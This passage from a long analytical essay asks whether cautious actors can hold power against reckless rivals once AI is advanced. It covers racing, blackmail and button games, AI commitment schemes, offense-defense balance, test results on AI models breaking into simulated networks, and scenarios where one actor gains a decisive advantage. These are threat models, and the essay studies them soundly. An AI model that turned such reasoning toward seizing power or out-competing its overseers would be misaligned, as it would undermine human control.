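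Carlsmith thinks people who worry about competition often confuse two problems. One is negative-sum contests, such as arms races and perhaps a race to settle space, in which everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Agreement can fix these contests because everyone wants them fixed. He is optimistic about this, partly because he hopes better technology will make promises easier to trust.

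Agreement can't help in the same way when one side's values are better suited to winning. His main example is the power maximiser. Someone who wants paperclips must eventually stop expanding and make some, so they would gladly agree to a less wasteful race. A power maximiser lacks that reason to agree because it likes the race itself.

Carlsmith's other examples are more ordinary: scruples about means, rivals who never stop to reflect, the effort of keeping successors faithful, and two handicaps that Christiano also lists, fragile human bodies and values that are hard to persuade others to accept. Carlsmith answers the objection that liberal societies have competed very well by saying that about a hundred years of evidence covers very few of the possible political systems.

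Carlsmith's remedy is to limit the competition. A world authority might forbid anyone to create power maximisers, or restrict population growth, military build-ups and the settlement of space. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Such an authority could become totalitarian, prove incompetent, or stifle newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. It might also fail to limit the competition, because people compete within institutions as well as between them, and competition at every level favours those who begin to value power for its own sake. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of this control, at least over power maximisers.

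A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that bad agents could have many of these handicaps too, such as scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was a little unfair, because he was free to pick whichever rival would beat good values, and some possible set of values would almost certainly have an advantage over one's own. He found hope in the possibility that the rivals that actually appear might not include the dangerous ones. But he thought that moral limits on means remained a worry whoever the rival was.

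The objection damages the selection argument even more, because that argument is about value-confident actors, not power maximisers. A regime whose doctrine forbids it to educate women or trade with unbelievers is certain of its values, but those values handicap it. Being sure what the future should look like helps with some things, such as recruiting followers and making alliances, but it doesn't in itself help anyone build factories. The regime must also spend resources on its doctrine and protect it from change.

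### Which kind of restraint survives?

These arguments are fairly favorable to postponing the final use of power. Postponing does take resources, since the people who will eventually decide must stay alive, remain free from manipulation, and have AI that really works on their behalf. If they have such AI, I see no general reason in these arguments why the other resources needed should grow with the economy. The policy is safest for a majority. A cautious minority can copy many of its rivals' methods, but not those that depend on numbers, and Taylor's theorem does not protect it.

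The strategy-stealing assumption does not support putting off the acquisition of power. Under the assumption, a cautious group could gain as much influence as a similarly sized rival, but a group that doesn't build the factories has chosen not to. To slow down without falling behind, it has to get its rivals to slow down too, or rely on being able to defend what it already has.

Refusing to use certain methods falls somewhere in between. How much power an actor loses depends on how useful those methods are and whether others will punish those who use them. An actor that won't commit fraud loses little where courts work well, but one that refuses to build a decisive weapon may lose everything to a rival that builds it. Uncertainty about values doesn't cause this problem, so an actor would still face it after deciding what it values.

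## Can a reckless rival extract concessions from a cautious one?

If a cautious actor minds a shared disaster more than its rival does, the rival may win concessions just by threatening to cause one, without having to outgrow or defeat the cautious actor. The cautious actor can't easily make the same threat, because few people would believe it.

### Who swerves?

Strategists study such threats with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the version in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. In each of the two stable outcomes, one driver swerves, the other goes straight, and neither could do better by changing course alone. The payoffs don't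 settle which driver should swerve.

Each driver therefore has to guess what the other will do. With these payoffs, going straight is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver will do the same is below 1/6 (about 17%). A driver who minds a crash far more, counting it as −99, should swerve if that chance is above 2%. An opponent who knows this has more reason to go straight. But the outcome in which the bolder driver swerves is still stable, and it would happen if both drivers expected it.

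Blackmail works in a similar way. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) points out that carrying out a threat usually hurts the blackmailer too, so the blackmailer has to make the threat plausible enough for the victim to give in. A victim who dreads the outcome needs less convincing. A threat may also be plausible because the person making it isn't fully in control. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) lists accidents and lapses in self-control among the sources of risk when nuclear powers push each other towards war.

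A driver can go further and throw the steering wheel out of the window, which leaves the other driver to decide whether they crash. According to *Strategic moves and commitment*, such a move works only if the opponent can see it and nobody can reverse it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

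Cautious actors can use this tactic too. A government unsure what the far future should look like can still pass a law forbidding its ministers to yield to threats. Schelling observes that American negotiators have a firmer position when Congress has limited what they can offer and won't meet again in time to change the limit. But he also describes two parties bargaining by letter. If each signs a final demand before reading the other's, both may be stuck with incompatible demands. An actor that dreads disaster finds that prospect worse, so it may hesitate while its rival commits.

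### The button game

Wei Dai devised a game in which a cautious player loses without anyone carrying out a threat. There are two players, A and B, and at most one can win. A most wants to win but would rather B win than no one, while B cares only about winning.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first. It can surrender, which gives B the victory, or press a button that ends the game with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. It can also pass, in which case B gets the same three options, with the button now giving B the 60% chance. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

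The way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. If A has passed, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will therefore press. A can foresee this, so at the start its options are worth:

- surrendering: 2
- pressing: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- passing, after which B presses: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

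A surrenders at once, and B gets everything it wanted without pressing the button. If A could have relied on B to pass, A would have passed too, with an expected payoff of 2.5. B's willingness to take the risk therefore lowers A's payoff by half a point and doubles B's from 1.5 to 3.

### When does the cautious player have to give way?

A's surrender depends on Dai's numbers. If A valued B's victory at 1 instead of 2, surrendering would be worth 1 and passing 0.6, but pressing would still be worth 1.8, so A would press. With Dai's other numbers unchanged, A surrenders only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8.

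Uncertainty about values can push an actor over that threshold, since an actor that thinks a rival's doctrine might be right has less to fear from the rival's victory. The selection argument, however, assumes that the rival's victory would be much worse than the outcome of deliberation. An actor that believes this is harder to blackmail, but it may take the gamble itself, with a 40% chance of disaster. B would then get nothing, although it would have won outright against a more tolerant opponent. So B has a reason to promise that it will rule gently, if it can make A believe the promise.

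A's surrender also depends on B preferring the gamble to peace. If peace were worth more than 1.8 to B, B would not press, and A could safely pass. This would happen if B had a better than 60% chance of winning a fair contest, or if B valued A's victory at more than 0.6.

With the other numbers unchanged, A surrenders only if the chance that pressing the button causes disaster is between a third and a half. Below a third, A would press it first, and above a half, B wouldn't dare to press it.

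Dai's game also gives A no way to concede only part of the prize. Suppose A could make a binding offer of a lottery that B wins 61% of the time. B would expect 1.83, slightly more than from pressing, and A would expect 2.39, much better than the 2 it gets by surrendering. B's threat would have improved its chances by only 11 percentage points. But if B could first commit to refusing anything short of surrender, A would surrender and get 2. A cautious actor must therefore concede something if its rival really prefers the gamble to peace and the cautious actor would rather concede than gamble. How much it concedes depends on who can make a final offer first.

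### Would bargaining be easy?

Dai presented the button game as a counterexample to the strategy-stealing assumption. The theorem supporting that assumption requires a fixed total payoff, but the total in the button game can be 3, 5 or 0.

One AI researcher replied that the real contest will be close to constant-sum once people can reliably give AI the goals they want, because those who care about the far future mostly want long-run resources, and the amount of these is roughly fixed. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. Dai answered that war is another exception, even if none breaks out, because the less altruistic side could threaten war and the other side couldn't copy that strategy.

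The same researcher expected negotiation to be fairly easy, because he thought few of the parties would value expansion for its own sake. Dai pointed out that negotiation is easy in his own game too. Nobody takes a risk, and no other outcome would be better for both players, yet the cautious player still does badly. For the selection argument, this is a good answer, because that argument is about who ends up with power, and an efficient bargain can still give most of it to the reckless side. But the game leaves out repeated dealings, in which an actor that surrenders once may invite the next threat and so has a reason to resist that A doesn't have.

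### Racing without threats

Competition can make everyone reckless even without threats. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of the n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

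Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team's own success replaces a rival's. The cost is the added risk in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

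s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, they choose full safety. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a lead of Δ can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

The table puts illustrative numbers into their formulas, with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody's capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all are public |
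|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities usually raise the risk here. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

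Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They also suggest steering research towards methods in which cutting corners gives little advantage. Secrecy might lower the risk in some races, but they warn that it also makes trust harder to build.

Because all the teams in this model are equally hostile, recklessness spreads without changing the winner, which is always the most capable team. The result is different if there are two teams, one with an enmity of 1 and the other with 0.5, μ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability. If each responds as well as it can to the other, the more hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and the milder one about 0.78. The milder team's restraint moderately lowers its chance of winning, to about 40%, but makes the race much safer, with a risk of disaster of about 28%, compared with 50% if both teams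 had an enmity of 1.

### Promises that machines can keep

AI systems may be able to bind themselves more firmly than Schelling's house buyer could. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, discusses this possibility in a research agenda. An AI might, for example, hand a negotiation to another system whose instructions the other side can inspect. Two AIs could then each promise to cooperate if and only if the other had made the same promise. But each could also lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource before learning that the other had done so. Promising to back down if the demands conflict may not help, because a rival that knows about the promise can exploit it by demanding more.

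The group's proposed remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to fight over territory. They could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They don't need to agree on a fair division, which is hard when each side expects, or claims to expect, the other to give way.

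Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to a version of chicken in which one driver has an extra option, worth 8 to his opponent and nothing to himself. He would not normally choose it, but if he does, the drivers can share the 8. They first promise to let a game of chicken on paper decide what they really do and who pays whom. If both write "dare", they get −2 each instead of −9. If both write "swerve", they get 4 each instead of 3. If only one writes "swerve", that driver gets 3 instead of 1, and the other still gets 5. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged, and daring is still the better choice only if the other driver is less than 1/6 likely to dare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the drivers will play the paper game as they would have played the original.

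Whether selfish parties would adopt such schemes is less clear. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that they would if they bargain through programs that can read each other's code, and if they believe that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. Each player is then sure of at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting, and each owner values their own favourite time slot at 3 and the other's at 1. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Renegotiating moves the meeting to a third slot worth 1 to each owner, the same as either would have got by giving in.

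The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments could rule them out. Parties might also demand more once they know that conflict would be less harmful, or insist on different improvements. Hasty commitments could, for example, rule out surrogate goals, where an AI gives its successor an additional goal so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of what its makers care about. As a sensible precaution, a developer might forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval, but this rule would prevent the AI from using a surrogate goal if a war had killed all the humans.

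These schemes mostly preserve each side's bargaining power. The group counts this as a merit because neither side becomes easier to exploit, but it also means that a reckless party keeps whatever advantage it had. A safe Pareto improvement could help in the version of the button game where A presses and both may lose. It could not help in Dai's original, because A has already surrendered and any change that helped A would hurt B.

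## Can cautious actors defend what they already hold?

A cautious actor can more easily refuse a reckless rival's demands if the rival cannot take what it wants by force. The cautious actor then only has to hold out while it thinks, not win the competition for power. Whether it can hold out depends largely on how much easier it is to defend than to attack. Political scientists have argued about this for decades, mostly with land armies in mind.

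### Why arming can backfire

Arming heavily to hold out can increase the danger. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned that if the German fleet ever became superior to Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain. Jervis thinks the British were partly right, because Germany did build its fleet against them, but they often forgot how threatening their own fleet looked to the Germans.

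A cautious actor has the same problem. It may intend to leave everyone alone while it deliberates, but its neighbours can see its weapons more easily than its intentions. Even if they believe its present leaders, those leaders can't bind their successors.

The dilemma is milder for states that can survive being cheated, because they can wait to see what others do instead of attacking at the first ambiguous sign of trouble. Jervis mentions the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how much restraint was safe. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

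Jervis distinguishes four cases, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | Attacking is the best protection, so peaceful states behave like aggressors | States alarm one another somewhat, but most can be fairly safe |
| Arms look different | Peaceful states can avoid alarming others and get some warning, but aggression may still pay | Peaceful states need no offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them |

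Jervis thinks that for most of history defence has had the advantage but has been hard to tell apart from offence. A cautious actor would be safest where defence has the advantage and the two are easy to tell apart. Jervis argues that Europe could have been in that position before 1914, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. But its leaders expected quick, decisive wars like Bismarck's, so they behaved as if offence had the advantage and hurried to strike first. A strong defence may not deter a rival that doesn't know how strong that defence is.

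### How large a share does a defender need?

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If this ratio is 3, a country that spends $1 billion on defence can stop any attacker that spends less than $3 billion.

A simple calculation turns this ratio into a minimum share of resources. Suppose both sides put everything they have into the contest, and the defender holds a share p of the total. The attacker has 1 − p, and fails if this is less than k × p. The defender is therefore safe if:

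p > 1 / (1 + k)

Suppose an attacker needs k times the defender's resources to win. At k = 3, a cautious coalition needs more than 25% of the two sides' combined resources to keep its territory, and at k = 10, only about 9%. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, with k at 0.5, it needs 67%. When k is high, the coalition can lose a great deal of relative power and still keep its territory.

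Actual defenders may need more than this. At k = 3, if the defender spends 5% of its resources on defence and the attacker spends 20% on arms, the defender needs 57% of the world's resources. Defenders must also defend one another. Ten allies with 3% of the world's resources each could jointly hold off a rival with the other 70%, but the rival would need only a little over 9% to overrun any one of them fighting alone.

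Defence also protects an actor's territory but not its share of the world's resources. A rival that can't conquer a cautious actor may outgrow it, and the cautious actor's share then shrinks towards the minimum it needs to be safe. If the two sides start level and the rival grows faster by s a year, the cautious side reaches that minimum after ln(k)/s years. The table shows this for two values of s, using invented numbers.

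| k | Share needed | Years to reach it at a 2-point gap | Years to reach it at a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 55 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9% | 115 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 230 | 23 |

Suppose the cautious side grows by 2% a year and its rival by 4%. After a century, the cautious side is about seven times as rich as when it started, but its share has fallen to 12%. At k = 3, it is open to conquest for the last 45 years of that century. Raising k from 3 to 10 would protect it for the whole century. If the gap in growth rates were 20 percentage points instead of 2, the same increase in k would delay its vulnerability by only six years.

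### Why nobody can look up the ratio

A weapon does not have a fixed value of k. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber uses the histories of railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons to challenge the usual view that some inventions favour attack and others defence. Biddle argues in *Military Power* that a new technology can have opposite effects depending on how armies use it. According to a 2005 review of the book, he thinks the way armies fight matters as much as their size or the quality of their equipment.

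Between the world wars, Britain and France expected defence to remain dominant, so they thought they could safely adopt a relaxed military posture. Germany wanted to change the status quo, and Jervis says it therefore devoted money and attention to finding a way out of the stalemate, which led to blitzkrieg. A state that wants to expand has more reason to look for such methods than one that only wants to be left alone, so a cautious actor should not assume that today's k will last.

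A cautious actor can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the advantage of attacking. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera treats this illusion as an urgent problem in its own right, because leaders who wrongly think conquest is easy may start wars out of fear. Some scholars doubt that an advantage for attackers makes war more likely. James Fearon has suggested that it makes the outcome of a war harder to predict, which could deter leaders who dislike risk. That would do little to protect a cautious actor from a reckless rival.

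### What happens when both sides spend more?

The threshold calculation treats k as constant however much the two sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that k often changes with spending. In several kinds of conflict, they expect more spending by both sides to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at several points along a border. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Only so many soldiers can usefully fit at one point, and defenders have an advantage wherever the two sides meet. In one version there are ten points, each defending soldier cancels two attackers, and each point can fit at most one unit of force.

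Suppose the attacker and the defender have one unit each. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, loses two-tenths and gets through with 0.8. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through. The figure is still 1.2 with three units each and falls to 0.8 with four. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the largest force that can fit there.

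At that level, the size of the attacker's army no longer matters. A defender with five units would be safe against five units or five hundred, so its safety would depend on how much it had, not on its share of the total. This matters a lot for the selection argument, because a cautious actor might become safer as it gets richer, even if its share shrinks. But the model covers one round of fighting with fixed technology. A rival that invents a way to fit more force into one place, or to attack without crossing the border, could make the old defences useless.

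Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds some at random. If each finds 10, the attacker will have, on average, 9 that the defender has missed. That average rises to 25 if each finds 50, falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero once the defender has found all 100.

Missile defence doesn't follow this pattern. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, ten missiles fired at a ship with ten interceptors will produce two hits on average, and a hundred missiles against a hundred interceptors will produce twenty. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could ever have enough interceptors in the air to stop everything, because they would get in one another's way.

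### Retaliation as a defence

A state that can't stop nuclear missiles can still deter an attack if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its own weapons would survive to strike back. Jervis thought missiles on submarines were especially suitable because one side's submarine missiles were not the main threat to the other side's. As long as the submarines remained hidden, each country could decide how many it needed without matching its rival's total. A cautious state with a small share of the world's resources could therefore be safe from conquest as long as it could afford a force that would survive.

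That safety has limits. A rival that learned to track submarines reliably could destroy them first, and Jervis regarded a world where offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart but attack is easy as unstable. He also noted that nuclear deterrence leaves the problem of violence below the nuclear threshold largely unsolved. A state might retaliate if someone invaded its homeland, but it would be very unlikely to if a rival claimed an unowned asteroid or, one day, another star system. A cautious government may also struggle to make its threat to retaliate believable.

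### Is AI making attack cheaper in cyberspace?

Recent evidence on AI and security is mostly about attack, and much of it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

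AISI also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3.

The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, although the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

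These costs seem tiny next to the five months that AISI needed to design, build and secure the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But k can't be calculated from them, because they leave out the cost of developing the models, and no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows's protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Nor do they show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thinks the simulated network may have been more secure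 than many real ones, and AISI regards its results as a minimum for what the models can do.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated searching to help attackers first, and to help defenders eventually if they came to find flaws faster than programmers introduced them. They also pointed out that automated tools may be more likely than people to find the same flaws as each other, which would help defenders.

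In their model, though, the defender closes a flaw simply by finding it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and install it on every affected machine, and an attacker can use the flaw until then. The evidence on how quickly AI lets defenders patch flaws is much weaker than the evidence on attack. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", a target many may miss. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years. If attackers' task lengths kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would double almost 13 times in those five years.

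Defenders have a little time if developers give them the best models first. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so this head start is shrinking.

Cyber weapons also make the security dilemma worse. An AI that a country trains to find flaws in its own power grid can find flaws in its neighbour's too. The neighbour can't tell from the tool which grid the country intends to use it on.

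### Drones, disease and persuasion

Cheap drones could help a weaker side hold out. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could strengthen Taiwan's defence by increasing an invader's losses and disrupting its supplies. But they think this depends on whether drones are affordable, production can survive a war, and armed forces change how they fight. A richer attacker can buy drones too, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing swarms to favour attackers at first. They consider it plausible but far from certain that defenders would later catch up by filling the air around a target with their own drones, which, unlike interceptor missiles, can hover and take on several attackers in turn.

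An engineered disease kills people without capturing anything, so it would appeal mainly to a rival that minded the deaths less or had protected its own population. The defender must protect people everywhere against an attacker who may need to succeed only once. However, some defences work even if nobody knows in advance which disease is coming. If each infected person would normally infect three others and better ventilation halves this, preventing just over a third of the remaining infections will make the outbreak shrink. Air filters also threaten nobody, so a country can install them without alarming its neighbours.

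The cost ratio applies least well to persuasion. A cautious actor needs a defence that filters out deception but lets good arguments through, because cutting itself off from outside arguments would end much of its deliberation. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, attempts this by adding context to a post when users who usually disagree find the note helpful. This may correct a misleading claim, but it would be much less useful against an AI that made a bad argument from true facts.

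### Can people tilt the balance on purpose?

If defence is valuable to cautious actors, they might try to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology. Lieber's work gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Damon Coletta, reviewing Lieber's later book, *War and the Engineers*, asked under what conditions, if any, people could engineer technology to preserve peace.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that are better for protecting than for destroying, without giving more power to central authorities. He calls this programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He thinks liberal societies do best when defence is easy, and he expects that when it is hard, a period of general conflict will end in rule by the strongest.

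Buterin accepts part of the selection argument. He says slowing technology down is unstable unless the world is totalitarian, because whoever cheats most will get ahead. He allows that restraint can work for a time, as with nuclear non-proliferation so far, but not forever. He rejects leaving defence to a central protector, because the protector can itself be dangerous. He thinks people who want to decentralise AI without favouring defence have no answer to someone who sets himself up as a protector and stays in charge permanently.

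In January 2025, Buterin cited progress on open-source vaccines, wider recognition that clean indoor air matters, and the success of Community Notes and prediction markets. He also listed cryptographic methods that let people prove facts about themselves without revealing anything else, and a day-long conference for people from these fields. Several of these are useful, but it is hard to say how much of the progress d/acc caused, since many of the people involved had been working on their projects for years. Recognising that clean air matters also falls far short of protecting most buildings, and nothing on the list would stop an army or a country with much better AI.

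The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who told him that his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that strong AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, people would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin's first suggestion is legal liability for harm done with AI. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, giving them a strong reason to secure it.

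If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips might, for example, run only if three international bodies authorised them each week, with no way to authorise one machine without authorising all of them. But he thinks that militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster and that governments would by default exempt their own from safety rules. A pause that left out military computers would restrain everyone except the actors he considers most dangerous, so this plan would need an agreement between rival powers.

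### What if the first mover leaves no time to respond?

The 80,000 Hours podcast opened its interview with Buterin about d/acc by describing a worst case in which progress comes in a sudden jump. Whoever first discovers some "magic leap", such as a hundredfold increase in computing power, immediately uses it to find the other possible improvements before anyone else, and takes over everything.

By the threshold calculation, if two sides start level and one multiplies its effective strength by 100, the other is left with about 1% of the total. It would need a k above 100 to be safe, and even a k of 10 would be a large advantage for defenders. The Zero Energy results show that a jump can happen on a particular task, since GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. But pass-or-fail tests can exaggerate such jumps, because a model that gets most of the way scores the same as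 one that gets nowhere. Breaking into a network is also much easier than taking over the world, which would probably also require factories, weapons and people or robots to occupy territory.

A short lead is most dangerous to a defender that has to react. A company can't patch its systems in time if the attack takes an hour, and a country can't convert its car factories to make drones if the war lasts a week. Defences already in place are less vulnerable. Air filters work even if nobody has noticed a new disease, and a submarine at sea can still retaliate after a rival's breakthrough, unless the breakthrough lets the rival find it or cut it off from its commanders. A cautious actor that expects sudden jumps therefore has to build such defences early, when they still look like a waste of money.

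## Can a rival outgrow cautious actors without attacking them?

Even if a cautious coalition's borders were secure, a rival could outgrow it until the coalition held a negligible share of the world's resources. With a constant gap in growth rates, that would take a very long time unless the gap was huge. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether AI could make it happen much faster, and whether the leading country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. The term is Nick Bostrom's, and it means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson calls the essay speculative and leaves out military questions, such as whether other countries would use force to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

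### Growth that feeds on itself

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries both do this, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI would change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers. A carmaker can't use its profits to create more adults, but it could use them to build robots and chips, whose output would pay for still more of them. Growth would then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate would rise as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

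In his simplest model, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. In convenient units, output is then

Y = 1 / (T − t)

where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. Suppose a second country follows the same path one year later. The table works out what happens to the two of them, as an illustration.

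| Years left before T | Leader's size relative to the laggard | Leader's share of the two | Time the leader needs to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times | 52% | 5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 67% | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 11 times | 92% | 18 days |
| 0.01 | 101 times | 99% | 2 days |

The laggard is never more than a year behind. Its share collapses because the leader fits more and more growth into that year.

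The model must break down before T, since no economy can produce an infinite amount. It probably breaks down well before the last row, because people or robots have to mine, move and assemble materials, and the Earth receives only so much sunlight. But the leader can get very far ahead even if growth stops accelerating much earlier. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

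The same rule applies to shorter leads. The next table assumes that both countries follow identical paths until growth settles at a steady doubling time.

| Leader's head start | Leader's share if output doubles every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 56% | 72% | 94% |
| 7 months | 60% | 83% | 99% |
| 1 year | 67% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 2 years | 80% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

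A one-year pause by one of two evenly matched countries would be a moderate setback if economies doubled every year, and close to a total loss if they doubled every month. Davidson estimates that physical capital, such as machines and factories, would double about once a year soon after AGI, and thinks it could eventually double in weeks.

### What the leader would have to give up

Trade makes it much harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would grow as one larger economy and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

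He thinks a country that leads in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70%, or China two-thirds. This is a weak precedent, because Britain took four centuries and conquered an empire in that time. The United States and its allies already produce just over half. His figures for the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any one of them left.

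No country can make everything it needs. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing. If cutting off trade reduced everybody's output to a third, the leader would keep its share, and in an economy that doubled every few weeks it would soon recover the loss. The leader might also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

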